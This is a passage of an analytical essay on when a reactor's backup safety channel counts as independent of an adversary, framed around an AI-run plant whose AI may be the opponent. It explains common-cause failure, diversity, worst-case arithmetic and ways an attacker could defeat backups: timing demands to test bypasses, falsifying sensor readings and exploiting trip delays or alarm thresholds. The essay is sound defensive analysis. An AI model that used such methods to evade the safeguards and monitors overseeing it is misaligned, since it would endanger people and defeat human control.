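# When a backup safety channel is independent of an adversary, not only of faults

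## What does "independent" mean in a reactor's safety systems?

Nuclear reactors, refineries and chemical works have safety systems separate from the equipment that runs them day to day. When pressure or temperature passes its limit, a safety system shuts the process down without waiting for the ordinary controls or an operator. Designers usually provide more than one safety system. Engineers call two of them independent when they expect no single fault, event or design error to disable both.

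This meaning works when the concern is equipment wearing out or designers making mistakes. It may not be enough against an intelligent opponent, who can study a backup, tamper with it, or work out when it will fail. The problem is even harder in a plant run by artificial intelligence (AI) if the AI is the suspected opponent. Nuclear engineers have spent more than half a century working out the ordinary meaning, so their practice is a good place to start.

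### From a pressure sensor to the control rods

Sizewell B is a pressurised water reactor on the English coast, in service since 1995. Its main protection system uses computers, and its second uses simple electronics of a kind that earlier British reactors had. An annex to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Criteria for Diverse Actuation Systems for Nuclear Power Plants* (2018) traces the second system's path from sensor to control rod.

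To detect high pressure in the reactor, four trip amplifiers each compare one pressure measurement with a fixed limit. Every amplifier sends its result to four parallel lines of logic, and each line signals a shutdown if at least two of the four amplifiers indicate high pressure. The same two-out-of-four rule applies at the contactors, heavy switches in the electricity supply to the control-rod drives, which open if at least two lines signal a shutdown. The drives then lose power, the rods drop into the core and absorb neutrons, and the chain reaction stops.

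Engineers call this kind of automatic protective action a trip, and a plant condition that requires one a demand. A channel is one complete path from measurement through decision to action. Each of Sizewell's four parallel trains is roughly a channel, and so is each protection system, on a larger scale. Redundancy means having more channels than the function needs. With two-out-of-four voting, the reactor will still trip if two trains are not working, and one faulty sensor cannot shut down a healthy reactor by itself.

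The ordinary control system, which keeps the reactor running, is the primary channel. A backup is a channel meant to make the plant safe when the primary fails or behaves incorrectly. Both of Sizewell's protection systems are backups, and the second also backs up the first.

Four identical trains give no protection against a mistake that all four contain. Sizewell's designers therefore made the two protection systems differ, an approach called diversity. They chose different technologies, suppliers and power distribution boards for the two systems. Where practicable, the systems also detect the same fault from different variables, or from the same variable measured in different ways.

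### One cause, several failures

Diversity is a defence against common-cause failure, in which two or more channels fail from a single event or cause. *Nuclear power plants* (IEC 62340, 2007), the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard on the subject, describes such a failure as the combination of a latent fault and a trigger. The latent fault is an undetected defect present in several channels, and the trigger reaches those channels together.

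A programming error is the standard example. Two computers run the same program, which mishandles a pressure that rises faster than any test covered. Both computers work for years. Then the pressure rises that fast, both receive the same inputs, and both fail when the plant needs them. The IAEA's *Protecting against Common Cause Failures in Digital I&C Systems* (2009) (I&C stands for instrumentation and control) counts failures as concurrent when the second comes too soon for anyone to have repaired the first. It also notes that a failure that only freezes a channel's outputs raises no alarm, so it stays hidden until the channel is tested or needed.

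A simple model shows why engineers worry so much about this. For two systems facing one demand:

P(both fail) ≈ c + p₁ × p₂

Here c is the probability that one cause disables both systems, and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that each fails for reasons of its own. (The exact version multiplies the product by 1 − c, which hardly matters when c is small.)

The safety case for Sizewell's second system claims a failure probability of about 1 in 10,000 per demand. If, purely for illustration, the first system is equally reliable and these figures cover only failures that each system has for its own reasons, the probability that both fail on the same demand is 1 in 100 million. Adding a shared cause that disables both once in a million demands raises that probability to 1.01 in a million, roughly a hundred times higher, even though only about one in a hundred of either system's failures is shared.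 Making the second system's own failures ten times rarer would then lower the total only to 1.001 in a million, an improvement of less than 1 per cent, because almost all of the remaining risk comes from the shared cause.

Of the three numbers, c is the hardest to estimate. Engineers can count worn-out relays, but software does not wear out, and identical programs given identical inputs produce identical outputs, right or wrong. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, complained that draft guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) pushed applicants towards assuming that a common-cause failure was certain, or at least very likely, and that this could distort a plant's risk results. In the *Response to Public Comments on Draft Standard Review Plan*, NRC staff disagreed and restated their view that there is not yet enough experience to be confident in any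 figure for the probability of digital common-cause failure. The formula is therefore more useful for showing where the risk lies than for calculating it.

This notion of independence also relies on IEC's view that a system meets the triggers of software faults at random during operation, and that software failures therefore occur at random too. That view is reasonable as long as nobody is choosing the operating conditions.

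### Four means of independence

Engineers keep c small mainly in four ways, each aimed at a particular kind of fault. The table combines the agency's 2018 guidance on diverse actuation with the practical measures in its 2009 report.

| Means | What engineers do | Fault it should stop |
|---|---|---|
| Physical separation | Put redundant equipment and cables in different places | Fire, flooding, steam jets, whipping pipes, explosions, failure of neighbouring equipment |
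| Electrical isolation | Pass signals through optical couplers, optical fibre or isolation amplifiers | An electrical fault that spreads from one system to the next |
| Limits on data exchange | Leave out data links, or restrict and check what crosses them | Corrupted or missing data from a failed system that disables a healthy one |
| Diversity | Use different designs, equipment, measured quantities or development teams | The same mistake in two systems |

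For data exchange, the surest measure is to have no link, but operators often need one to see what the backup is doing. The second protection system at Novovoronezh Unit 6, a Russian reactor, uses one-way buffers. Its hardwired logic sends status data through them to programmable monitoring units, which have a separate power supply, so a malfunction in those units should not affect the protection logic.

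Diversity is the least straightforward of the four, because different kinds of it catch different mistakes. Suppose the specification sets the pressure limit too high. A second system from another manufacturer will have the same wrong limit, because both manufacturers build to the same specification. Tripping on temperature as well as pressure helps, because temperature has its own limit and logic. The IAEA accordingly rates signal diversity as effective against errors in the functional requirements and equipment diversity as ineffective against them.

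Using different makers does not guarantee different faults. The IAEA warned in 2009 that separate teams writing software to the same specification may produce programs with common faults, and that competing vendors may buy the same electronic components. The 2018 guidance adds that designers tend to make similar errors. An engineer who claims diversity therefore has to state which mistake the difference is meant to guard against.

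### How the standards define independence

Under IEC's definition, two systems are independent if each can do its job whatever the other does, including failing; if the event they must respond to does not impair them; and if both are robust against outside influences that could reach them together, such as earthquakes and electromagnetic interference. All three conditions concern faults or events. The standard includes human action as a possible trigger of a latent fault, but the human contribution it lists among the causes of failure is human error, which it defines as an action with an unintended result.

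American regulation is similar. Under General Design Criterion 22, one of the NRC's basic design rules for reactors, the protection system must keep working despite the effects of natural phenomena, normal operation, maintenance, testing and postulated accidents on its redundant channels. Criterion 24 limits the connections between protection and control systems so that safety is "not significantly impaired".

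Branch Technical Position 7-19 is the NRC staff's main guide to reviewing digital protection systems. Its ninth revision, NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (May 2024), is limited by its full title to common-cause failure "due to latent design defects", and a footnote gives the term that meaning throughout. An applicant must look for vulnerabilities to such failures and show that each postulated failure is reasonably prevented, mitigated or not significant for risk. If the failure is significant and no other measure is adequate, the plant must have a diverse means of performing the same function or a different one. To receive credit for this backup, the applicant must document why it is unlikely to fail from the same design defect.

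### Where two systems may share a sensor

Fully separate protection systems would each have their own sensors, as Sizewell's do. At many plants, the systems share at least some sensors. The IAEA describes designs ranging from small backups that share practically all their sensors with the main protection system to large backups with a dedicated set.

How a backup should differ from the main system depends on which failure the designer is guarding against. To protect against a software defect in the main system's logic, the backup needs different logic but can read the same sensors. If the main system might not recognise an accident at all, the backup needs another way of detecting it. Japan's advanced boiling water reactors take their backup shutdown signals from sensors that are independent of the main protection system's.

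The American rule on failure to shut down, 10 CFR 50.62, covers an "anticipated transient without scram": a disturbance that operators expect during the plant's life, such as a loss of feedwater, followed by a failure of the control rods to go in. When the NRC adopted the rule in 1984, it required backup equipment, from the sensor output to the final actuation device, that is diverse from the reactor trip system. This requirement doesn't cover the sensor itself, so one instrument may serve both systems. The NRC has been rewriting its regulations, so a designer should check the text in force. In Branch Technical Position 7-19, the NRC accepts the equipment installed for such events as a diverse way of tripping the reactor, provided that it is not vulnerable to the same common-cause failure.

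Sharing sensors between the two systems is a defensible choice when the concern is ordinary faults. Sensors are simpler than the logic behind them, and voting among redundant sensors deals well with the random failure of one. But a false reading that gets past the voting gives both systems the wrong input, however different their logic.

### What this account does well

A stricter criterion has to build on the fault-based account, which has strengths, including that engineers can test it. An inspector can follow the cable routes, apply a fault voltage to an isolation device, or compare two parts lists. Reviewers can also divide a design into blocks, chosen so that a failure inside one should not spread to another, and examine how each pair differs.

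In 1969 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, asked reactor manufacturers to examine their designs systematically for common-cause failures. Evidence the IAEA reviewed in 2018 suggests that faulty requirements and errors that maintenance staff introduce or trigger are dominant causes. In one study it cites, most potential common-cause events came from problems other than software. The agency found no direct link between digital safety equipment and common-cause failure, but such failures are so rare that this is weak reassurance.

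Engineers can also use this account to decide when to leave a backup out. Diverse systems add complexity, which creates new ways to fail and causes more needless trips. For a rare event such as a large loss of coolant, the IAEA reports that a diverse backup for the electronics typically adds little, because most of the risk comes from pumps and valves. The backup might even raise the risk slightly. For frequent events such as a turbine trip, the benefit may be significant.

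Independence from faults is necessary even when there is no adversary. If a backup shares a vulnerable power supply with the primary channel, an accidental failure of that supply can disable both.

### Where malicious acts come in

The safety texts address sabotage but mostly treat it as another department's responsibility. The NRC's list of features that can support defence in depth, the layering of protective measures, includes control of access to parts that someone could tamper with or corrupt. The NRC also wants assurance that safety systems have no electronic path for unauthorised access, and would consider a one-way hardware device acceptable. But when an applicant describes cybersecurity features, NRC staff check only that those features do not make the safety system less reliable.

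The IAEA came closest to connecting the two subjects in 2009, when it acknowledged that internal or external threats can lead to common-cause failures by introducing faults or triggering latent ones. But it left the matter to the plant's security plan.

The IAEA covers attacks in separate guidance, *Computer Security of Instrumentation and Control Systems at Nuclear Facilities* (2018), which excludes human error and random equipment failure from its definition of malicious acts. The agency warns that an attack could bypass several levels of defence in depth or make them fail simultaneously. It also advises plants not to rely on the safety analysis alone, because a cyber attack might put the facility into conditions that the analysis does not cover.

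## What happens to the arithmetic of redundancy when failures are chosen?

The IAEA's warning about attacks points to a weakness in how engineers usually calculate how often two channels will fail together. They average over the conditions the plant is likely to meet, and that average is misleading when an attacker chooses the conditions.

### Why failures cluster without a shared fault

Suppose an emergency cooling system has two similar pumps, either of which is enough, and the first fails to start when needed. Littlewood (1996) explains in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* that the second pump is now more likely to fail than its record suggests, because conditions are probably hard on pumps of this type. In the extreme case, every such pump fails in one environment in ten and works in the other nine. Two pumps then fail together on 10 per cent of demands, as often as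 a single pump would, rather than the 1 per cent expected if their failures were independent.

The general version needs a symbol, x, for the condition that the channels face. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, define it broadly. For a reactor's protection system, one x is the whole course of temperatures, pressures and flow rates that the sensors report during a demand. Three more symbols describe what happens:

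- P(x) is the probability that the next condition is x.
- θA(x) is the probability that channel A fails when the condition is x.
- θB(x) is the same probability for channel B.

Suppose that once x is fixed, a failure of A gives no further information about B. (Anything else that affects both channels, such as heavy traffic on a network they share, goes into the description of x.) The probability that both fail on x is then θA(x) × θB(x), and averaging over all conditions gives:

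P(both fail) = Σ P(x) θA(x) θB(x)

Now write QA and QB for the average failure probabilities of the two channels. The covariance of θA and θB measures whether they rise and fall together. For each condition, take the amount by which θA(x) exceeds its average, multiply it by the amount by which θB(x) exceeds its own, and average the results:

cov(θA, θB) = Σ P(x) (θA(x) − QA)(θB(x) − QB) = Σ P(x) θA(x) θB(x) − QA × QB

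Rearranging gives the standard result:

P(both fail) = QA × QB + cov(θA, θB)

QA × QB is the prediction under independence, and the covariance is the correction to it. The covariance is positive when conditions that are hard for A tend to be hard for B too, zero when there is no such tendency, and negative when each channel tends to be strong where the other is weak. It covers more than the common-cause term in the simpler formula for two systems, because it can be positive without a shared part or triggering event if some conditions are harder than others for both channels.

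Littlewood and colleagues give an invented example with five possible demands. The most common makes up 99 per cent of all demands, and every program handles it correctly. On the other four, the chance that a newly written program fails ranges from 10 to 70 per cent. An average program fails on 0.58 per cent of demands, so if failures were independent, two programs written separately would fail together on about 0.003 per cent. They actually fail together on 0.37 per cent, roughly 110 times the predicted rate, because the programmers found the same problems difficult even though they did not copy each other.

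### What separately written programs did

In N-version programming, several teams write programs to the same specification, a computer runs all of them, and a voter takes the majority answer. Its advocates assumed that programs written independently would also fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

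Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system. Each program read simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million random cases and checked 241 results per case against a 28th program that they had good reason to trust.

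Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two of those tests, eight programs failed at once. Many of the joint failures involved programs from both universities.

About half the faults involved two or more programs. One concerned recognising three points on a straight line, which a program can do by checking whether the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This fault caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson attributed the mistake to a poor understanding of geometry rather than to the specification.

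The experiment used one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson said that the result might not extend to other programs and that it did not show N-version programming to be useless. Some proponents of the method criticised them anyway. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the work tested one hypothesis, that failures are statistically independent. Littlewood and colleagues also point out that, in the same data, systems that voted among three of the programs were on average ten times more reliable than single programs, although some of these trios were considerably worse than some single programs.

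### Letting an adversary choose the condition

The weights P(x) describe the conditions that chance sends. If an adversary chooses instead, those weights drop out of the formula, and the average becomes a maximum:

P(both fail) = the largest value of θA(x) θB(x), over every x that the adversary can create

An adversary who can create any condition and knows which is worst does at least as well as chance, and usually much better, because an average can never exceed the largest value in it. In the five-demand example, the hardest demand defeats 70 per cent of the programs that teams might write. An attacker who sends it defeats both channels with probability 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 per cent, compared with 0.37 per cent for an accidental demand. If the attacker can first inspect the two programs and choose a demand to exploit their particular flaws, the figure is 58 per cent.

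The gap can be much wider. Suppose there are a million equally likely conditions, each channel fails on 1,000 of them, and exactly one condition defeats both. Each channel fails once in 1,000 demands, so if the channels were independent, both would fail together once in a million. That matches the actual rate, so the covariance is zero and the channels are statistically independent. Yet an adversary who can find and create that one condition can defeat both channels every time.

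An adversary who chooses the conditions can defeat both channels even when their failures have negative covariance. Suppose that each channel fails on 2,000 of a million equally likely conditions, and that they have only one of these in common. Independence predicts four joint failures in a million, so the pair fails together a quarter as often as independent channels would. The adversary still has a 100 per cent chance of success, because they can choose the one condition on which both channels fail.

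How hard the condition is to find depends on what the attacker can study. An attacker with no information has to guess, and each guess has the same one-in-a-million chance as an accident. An attacker with a copy of channel A can test all million conditions on it, keep the 1,000 that defeat it, and try those on the plant, which takes about 500 tries on average. An attacker with copies of both channels can identify the shared condition in advance and needs only one try.

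Random testing is unlikely to reveal a shared failure to the defender. According to Littlewood and colleagues, about 46,000 demands without a failure give 99 per cent confidence that a system fails no more than once in 10,000 demands, and engineers completed a test of that size for Sizewell B's computer-based protection system. In the million-condition example, a test of 46,000 random demands would miss the shared condition more than 95 per cent of the time. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that at very high levels of reliability no experiment can justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Even that assumption would not be enough for the defender of a plant under attack, who needs to know whether there is any shared failure that the attacker can trigger.

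Two recent experiments with AI-written code give some idea of how differently the average and the worst case can behave. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents as the programmers. Forty-eight programs passed the entry test. Two or more of them failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. The most common fault was calculating the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them. Majority voting still cut the mean number of failures by about two-thirds, from 387 for a single program to 131 across all possible trios.

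When an attacker can choose the input, the share of systems with any failing input matters more. That share fell much less, from 44 per cent for single programs to 32 per cent for trios. Both percentages are minimums, since a million tests will not find every failing input.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) studied solutions by 12 language models to 224 programming problems. They used a scoring rule closer to the attacker's, counting a voting system as correct only if it passed every test for a problem. Voting among five programs raised the average score from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half the gain that independent failures would have allowed. Sets of programs from a single model achieved less than 30 per cent of that possible gain.

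### Repeated attempts and disabled channels

The worst condition may not defeat both channels every time. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and nobody stops the attacker, the probability of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 1 per cent chance per try, 300 tries give about a 95 per cent chance of at least one success.

Real demands on a reactor's protection system are likely to be months apart. At one every two months, 300 demands would take 50 years. An attacker whose failed attempts take little effort and raise no alarm may make 300 in a week. If the operators notice and shut the attacker out after ten tries, the chance that at least one try succeeds is just under 10 per cent. A failure probability per demand is therefore of little use for judging the risk of an attack without an estimate of how many attempts the attacker will get.

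If no condition defeated both channels in the million-condition example, the probability of joint failure would be zero for accidents and for an adversary who can only choose the condition. But an adversary who can first disable channel B makes θB(x) equal to 1 for every x, so any of the 1,000 conditions that defeat A then causes a joint failure. The adversary may not even need to create one of these conditions, because ordinary accidents would now cause a joint failure once in 1,000 demands.

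Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016), in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, call this kind of attack "stealthy" because its effect is delayed until another channel fails by accident. Their calculations exclude one version, in which the attacker feeds false messages into a single channel, because they expect that ordinary checks would probably catch it. That is reasonable for a system that continually compares its channels, but less reassuring for a shutdown system that is on standby most of the time, where a frozen channel may go unnoticed.

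### Does probability still apply to a deliberate attack?

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, give the best reply to the objection that probability has no place in security. A security engineer might raise this objection because attackers act on purpose, so there seems to be nothing random to measure.

Littlewood and Strigini argue that probability applies to deliberate attacks for the same reason it applies to software failures. Nobody knows which faults a program contains or which inputs it will receive next, so its failures in service are uncertain, even though a program that fails on a particular input will fail on it every time. Engineers used to call such failures "systematic" and say that probability did not apply to them. An attacker acts deliberately, but the system's owner does not know who will attack, when, or how, and the attacker does not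 know everything about the system. Probability here expresses the strength of a belief, and it does not require a long record of similar attacks.

They also ask what people mean by "sufficiently secure" without any notion of probability. They accept that the numbers will often be educated guesses, but think that a calculation can still show that one design is better than another over a wide range of guesses, and that it exposes an expert's assumptions to criticism.

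Littlewood and Strigini also argue that independence is "clearly not the optimum result". Keeping two systems apart achieves independence at best, but making them different can in principle do better. A designer who knows their weaknesses can match them deliberately, for example by pairing hardware that is most reliable in the cold with hardware that is most reliable in the heat. They apply this to intrusion detectors, programs that watch a network for hostile activity. The two detectors that perform best alone may not make the best pair, because they may miss the same attacks. Littlewood and Strigini therefore want evaluators to report how well a detector performs against each type of attack, since published tests often give only an average.

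Ralph Langner, a consultant on the security of industrial control systems, writes that safety analysts often check only that no single component failure can have unacceptable consequences. If asked about another critical component failing at the same time, they may answer that this is beyond the single-failure assumption. They have tended to exclude such combinations as too unlikely because nobody has seen them happen. Langner replies that an attacker would logically manipulate several components together to violate the assumptions behind the safety design. He calls the result "coordinated malfunction". His short piece has no data and ends by recommending his firm's analysis software, but his argument doesn't depend on either.

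Much of this is compatible with what Littlewood and Strigini say. They also think claims of independence are rarely correct. They concede that intruders who discover a hole may exploit it intensively until someone fixes it, and they note that attackers control the mix of attacks. Langner objects to a particular low number, which analysts derived from accidents and then relied on for attacks. He does not reject probability in general, and someone who treats probability as a degree of belief could agree that this number is wrong.

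The remaining dispute seems to be whether P(x) stays the same after the designer has acted, although neither text puts it that way. Suppose that 90 per cent of attacks are of type 1 and 10 per cent are of type 2. One pair of detectors misses 1 per cent of type 1 and 50 per cent of type 2. Another pair misses 8 per cent of both. The first pair is better on average, missing 5.9 per cent of attacks compared with 8 per cent. But if attackers learn that the first pair is in use, they will switch to type 2, and it will miss half of their attacks. The averaging method that Littlewood and Strigini recommend favours the first pair unless the designer anticipates the switch. Langner's approach favours the second, because it starts from what an attacker could do, without relying on the attacker's past habits.

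Which approach is better depends on the attacker. Littlewood and Strigini point out that large crowds of vandals leave plenty of data and may behave predictably, whereas statistical extrapolation is "close to impossible" for a one-off attack by a hostile government. A reactor's designers have more reason to worry about the hostile government, so the worst condition the adversary can create seems the better test of their backup. Probability is still useful for estimating how likely the adversary is to have the knowledge and access that the attack requires.

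### Measuring the attacker's effort

Gashi and colleagues put that question in a form that designers can calculate with. They ask how much effort an adversary needs to reach a given probability of success, whereas reliability engineers ask how long a system will run before it fails.

The paper's example, based on an industrial system, is an electric motor and its controller. Three sensors measure the motor's position, and each sends encrypted readings to the controller along its own cable. The controller takes a two-out-of-three vote on the readings, and commands return to the motor in the same way. Because of the vote, an attacker who can tap the cables must break the encryption on two channels to forge messages, which the paper calls an integrity breach. Reading the messages, a confidentiality breach, requires breaking only one channel.

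The encryption keys are fixed in the hardware for the life of the system. A patient attacker can record some messages and spend months or even ten years searching for the keys offline. Keeping the design secret offers little protection, since much of it is published and the attacker may be able to buy an identical controller.

In one attack scenario, a weakness has reduced the number of possible keys to T, and the attacker tries them one by one. After t tries, the attacker has searched a fraction τ = t/T. If all three channels use the same key, the probability of an integrity breach is τ. If the keys are different and chosen independently, it is about τ²/2, assuming the attacker uses the best strategy and works on one channel until its key turns up, then starts on another. Each wrong key eliminated makes the next guess on that channel more likely to be right, so switching early wastes effort.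 Splitting the work equally among the three channels gives only about τ²/3.

Different keys help most when the attacker can search only a small part of the possibilities. An attacker needs over three times as much effort to have a 20 per cent chance of success against different keys as against a single key, and almost ten times as much for a 2 per cent chance. But an attacker who can search everything needs only twice the effort to be certain of success. Different keys therefore add a lot of protection when the encryption is already fairly strong, but very little when it is weak.

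Voting also works better against this attacker than against accidents. If each of three channels fails by accident with a small probability Q, and the failures are independent, a two-out-of-three system fails with probability about 3Q². For the key search, the probability is τ²/2, which is six times smaller for the same single-channel probability. An accident can strike all three channels at once, while this attacker has one budget, and effort spent on one channel does not help with the next.

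The other scenario is a corrupted supply chain. Some encryption products on the market contain a fatal flaw that the attacker knows about. The designer cannot tell which products are flawed and chooses at random. The table shows the results for a large market in which a tenth of the products are flawed, calculated from Gashi and colleagues' formulas for a flawed fraction q.

| Products used in the three channels | Attacker can forge messages (two channels flawed) | Attacker can read messages (one channel flawed) |
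|---|---|---|
| One product in all three | q = 10% | q = 10% |
| Two products | q = 10% | 2q − q² = 19% |
| Three products | 3q² − 2q³ = 2.8% | 1 − (1 − q)³ = 27.1% |

Adding a second product doesn't make forgery less likely, because one of the two products has to serve two channels, and a flaw in that product is enough to forge a message. A third product does make forgery less likely, unless more than half the products on the market are flawed, in which case it makes forgery more likely. Each added product also increases the chance of buying a flawed one, and a single flawed channel is enough to expose the messages.

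This is one way an added channel can enlarge the attack surface, the set of points where an attacker can try to get in. Whether the extra exposure is worth accepting depends on how much harm each kind of breach would do. When few products are flawed, Gashi and colleagues find that using three different products reduces the overall risk if forged messages would do more than about twice as much harm as stolen ones. If three out of seven products are flawed, forged messages would have to do more than eight times as much harm. They expect most systems that a sophisticated saboteur would attack to meet the condition, since forged commands can cause accidents.

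The same trade-off appears in a shutdown system where any one of several channels can trip the plant. An attacker must breach every channel to prevent a trip, but only one to cause a false trip. If there are four channels with different keys and the attacker can search a tenth of the possibilities, the attacker has about four chances in a million of blocking a shutdown and a 10 per cent chance of causing a false one. A false trip is usually the safer outcome, but it costs the operator money.

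These results still depend on assumptions of independence. Gashi and colleagues say that unjustified assumptions of independence have been the "Achilles's heel" of many analyses of redundancy, and that their own model contains some. They assume that the designer assigns each key independently and that finding one key does not help the attacker find the next. If a single file contains all three keys, an attacker who steals it will find three channels no harder to defeat than one.

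## What must an adversary be unable to do for a backup to count as independent?

To judge whether a backup is independent under attack, an engineer has to start with what the adversary can do. Comparing cable routes, power supplies and parts lists gives the engineer no reason to look at a file of stolen keys, because it isn't part of any channel. The file matters only because of what a thief could do with it.

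Independence by fault source is the ordinary kind, which concerns faults and design errors. A backup is independent by reach if an adversary cannot observe, influence or predict it in a way that helps make it fail when needed. An adversary's reach includes what they can do directly and through other people, tools or the plant itself.

The words "in a way that helps" are essential. A clerk who copies the backup's status into a logbook every morning observes the backup, but can do no harm with that knowledge alone.

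### Observing the backup

Suppose technicians switch off a backup for eight hours each month to test it. Engineers call this a bypass, and a light on the control panel shows when it is on. A month has about 730 hours, so if the events that require the backup happen at random, about one in 91 will occur during a bypass. A plant with one such event a year would therefore face one without its backup about every 91 years.

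An adversary who can both see the light and cause a demand can wait for the light to come on and then raise the pressure. If the tests are evenly spaced and the adversary starts watching at a random moment, the wait will average about 15 days and never exceed about 30. The backup's parts are as reliable as before, but the adversary now chooses when the demand comes.

Covering the light won't help much if the maintenance schedule also lists the test or a technician mentions it in an email. One-way buffers like those at Novovoronezh don't solve the problem either, because an intruder in the monitoring units could read the status data they let out.

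A better remedy is to make the observation less useful. In a system with four trains, any two of which can trip the reactor, technicians can bypass one train at a time. The other three can still trip the reactor, so an adversary gains much less by waiting for the light.

### Influencing the backup

An adversary can make a backup fail without touching its logic. If a false signal holds the pressure reading at its normal value, a trip that relies on it will not act when the real pressure rises. *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2012) cites a similar case, in which someone pumped water out of an irrigation system while falsifying the water level measurements.

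An adversary must also be unable to change the backup's settings or disable it by cutting its power. If someone with a maintenance laptop raises the trip limit from 160 bar to 200, the trip will work as set but act too late. Cutting the power disables a backup that needs electricity to act, but Sizewell's control rods drop when their drives lose power.

The adversary can also manipulate the staff. If the adversary causes a false trip every few days, the operators may conclude that the backup is faulty and switch it off.

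### Predicting the backup

Pressure readings are noisy, so a designer may add a delay before a backup trips. If the backup trips only after the pressure has stayed above the limit for five seconds, an adversary who knows this can raise the pressure above the limit for four seconds, let it fall below for one, and repeat. The vessel then spends 48 minutes of every hour above its limit and the backup never acts, even if the repeated strain is enough to crack the vessel. The adversary may need only a copy of the manual to learn the delay, and doesn't have to watch the backup or tamper with it.

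Alarm thresholds create a similar blind spot. In the system that Teixeira and colleagues model, a detector compares the plant's measurements with a mathematical model's predictions and raises an alarm when the difference reaches a threshold. Engineers have to set the threshold high enough to keep false alarms rare. This allows what Teixeira and colleagues call a bias injection attack, in which false data can push the plant into an unsafe state without setting off the alarm. The attacker needs only limited knowledge of the model and no information about the plant's current state.

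### Putting a number on independence

These examples show what to look for, but they do not measure how independent a backup is. The following definition is a proposal made here, not a quotation from a standard or a published paper:

*A backup is independent of an adversary to within ε if no strategy open to that adversary raises the backup's chance of failing on a real demand by more than ε above its chance on ordinary demands.*

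In symbols, let q be the probability that the backup fails on an ordinary demand, one that arises without the adversary. Let q(s) be the probability that it fails on a real demand when the adversary follows strategy s. The condition is:

q(s) − q ≤ ε, for every strategy s open to the adversary

A strategy is a complete plan for what to watch, what to tamper with, when and under which conditions to cause a demand, and how to respond to what the adversary learns along the way. It can therefore include choosing the worst condition, as in the earlier formula for two channels, and tampering that creates new failures. The primary channel does not appear in the definition because the backup has to work whatever the primary is doing.

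The table applies the definition to the monthly test, assuming that the backup fails only when it is in bypass.

| What the adversary can do | Best strategy | Chance that the backup fails | Smallest ε that satisfies the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| See the light, but not cause a demand | Nothing better than waiting for an accident | 1.1% | 0 |
| Cause a demand, but not find out when the tests are | Strike at a random time | 1.1% | 0 |
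| See the light and cause a demand | Wait for the light, then strike | 100% | 98.9% |

The same backup can thus be completely independent of one adversary and almost completely exposed to another, so a claim of independence has to name the adversary and should include likely accomplices. Acting alone, a cleaner who can see the panel or a hacker who can raise the pressure is harmless to this backup, but together they can defeat it every time.

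No backup is independent of everyone, since a person with the keys, the right tools and enough time can defeat almost anything. A usable claim covers only adversaries with specified limits. For example, an engineer might say that a backup is independent, to within 1 in 1,000, of anyone who controls the plant's network but cannot enter the equipment room.

A backup with a small ε can still be unreliable. If a backup depends on a valve that has rusted shut, it fails on every demand. No strategy can make it worse, so it is independent of every adversary with ε equal to zero. Engineers also need to know q, because q + ε is the upper limit on the chance of failure under attack. For a backup that fails on 1 in 10,000 ordinary demands, an ε of 1 in 100 would let an adversary make failure up to 101 times as likely.

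That limit applies to each demand. If the strategies considered include those in which the adversary learns from earlier attempts, the chance that the same backup fails at least once in n demands is at most n × (q + ε), or about 10 per cent for ten demands.

The definition limits only increases in the chance of failure, so a backup that works better under attack than in accidents also satisfies it. The definition therefore does not rule out the better-than-independent designs that Littlewood and Strigini favour.

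Its main weakness is that ε is hard to measure, because random tests may never include the adversary's best strategy. If a team hired to attack the backup defeats it half the time, ε is about a half or more for any adversary with the same access and skill. But a team that fails may have missed a strategy that works. The case for a small ε therefore has to rest mainly on showing that routes of attack are closed, for example that no wire connects the backup to the network. Where a route stays open, estimating ε will often be a matter of judgement.

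### Does a good backup have to be unpredictable?

The requirement about prediction seems to exclude some of the best backups. For example, a pressure switch wired directly to the rod drives might cut their power at 160 bar, and anyone who reads the manual knows what it will do at every pressure. A rule that backups must behave unpredictably would exclude this switch but might allow a faulty one that opened at random.

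But a backup can behave predictably as long as the adversary can't predict its failures. Knowing how a backup behaves helps an adversary only if it leads to a strategy that makes failure more likely. If the switch works in every condition that the adversary can create, no such strategy exists, and ε is zero even if the adversary knows exactly how the switch works. The trip with the five-second delay is just as predictable, but the adversary can create a condition in which it fails.

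A designer can make a backup independent of an adversary by ensuring that the adversary cannot cause any of the conditions in which the backup fails. The alternative is to leave some conditions that the adversary could cause, but keep the adversary from finding out what they are. This is weaker because designs are hard to keep secret.

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a linguist who wrote about military ciphers, similarly argued that a cipher should remain safe even if the enemy captures the whole system except the key. An army can change a stolen key quickly but needs years to replace every cipher machine. By the same reasoning, an engineer estimating ε should assume that the adversary has the backup's drawings and manual. The pressure switch has one advantage over a cipher, which is that it has no key to steal.

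Randomness helps when a checker cannot look at everything. Suppose an inspector has time to examine 10 of a plant's 100 safety valves each week. If the inspector always chooses the same ten, an adversary who knows the list can sabotage one of the other 90 and never be caught. If the inspector draws a new ten at random each week, the chance of finding a sabotaged valve is 10 per cent in the first week and 65 per cent within ten weeks.

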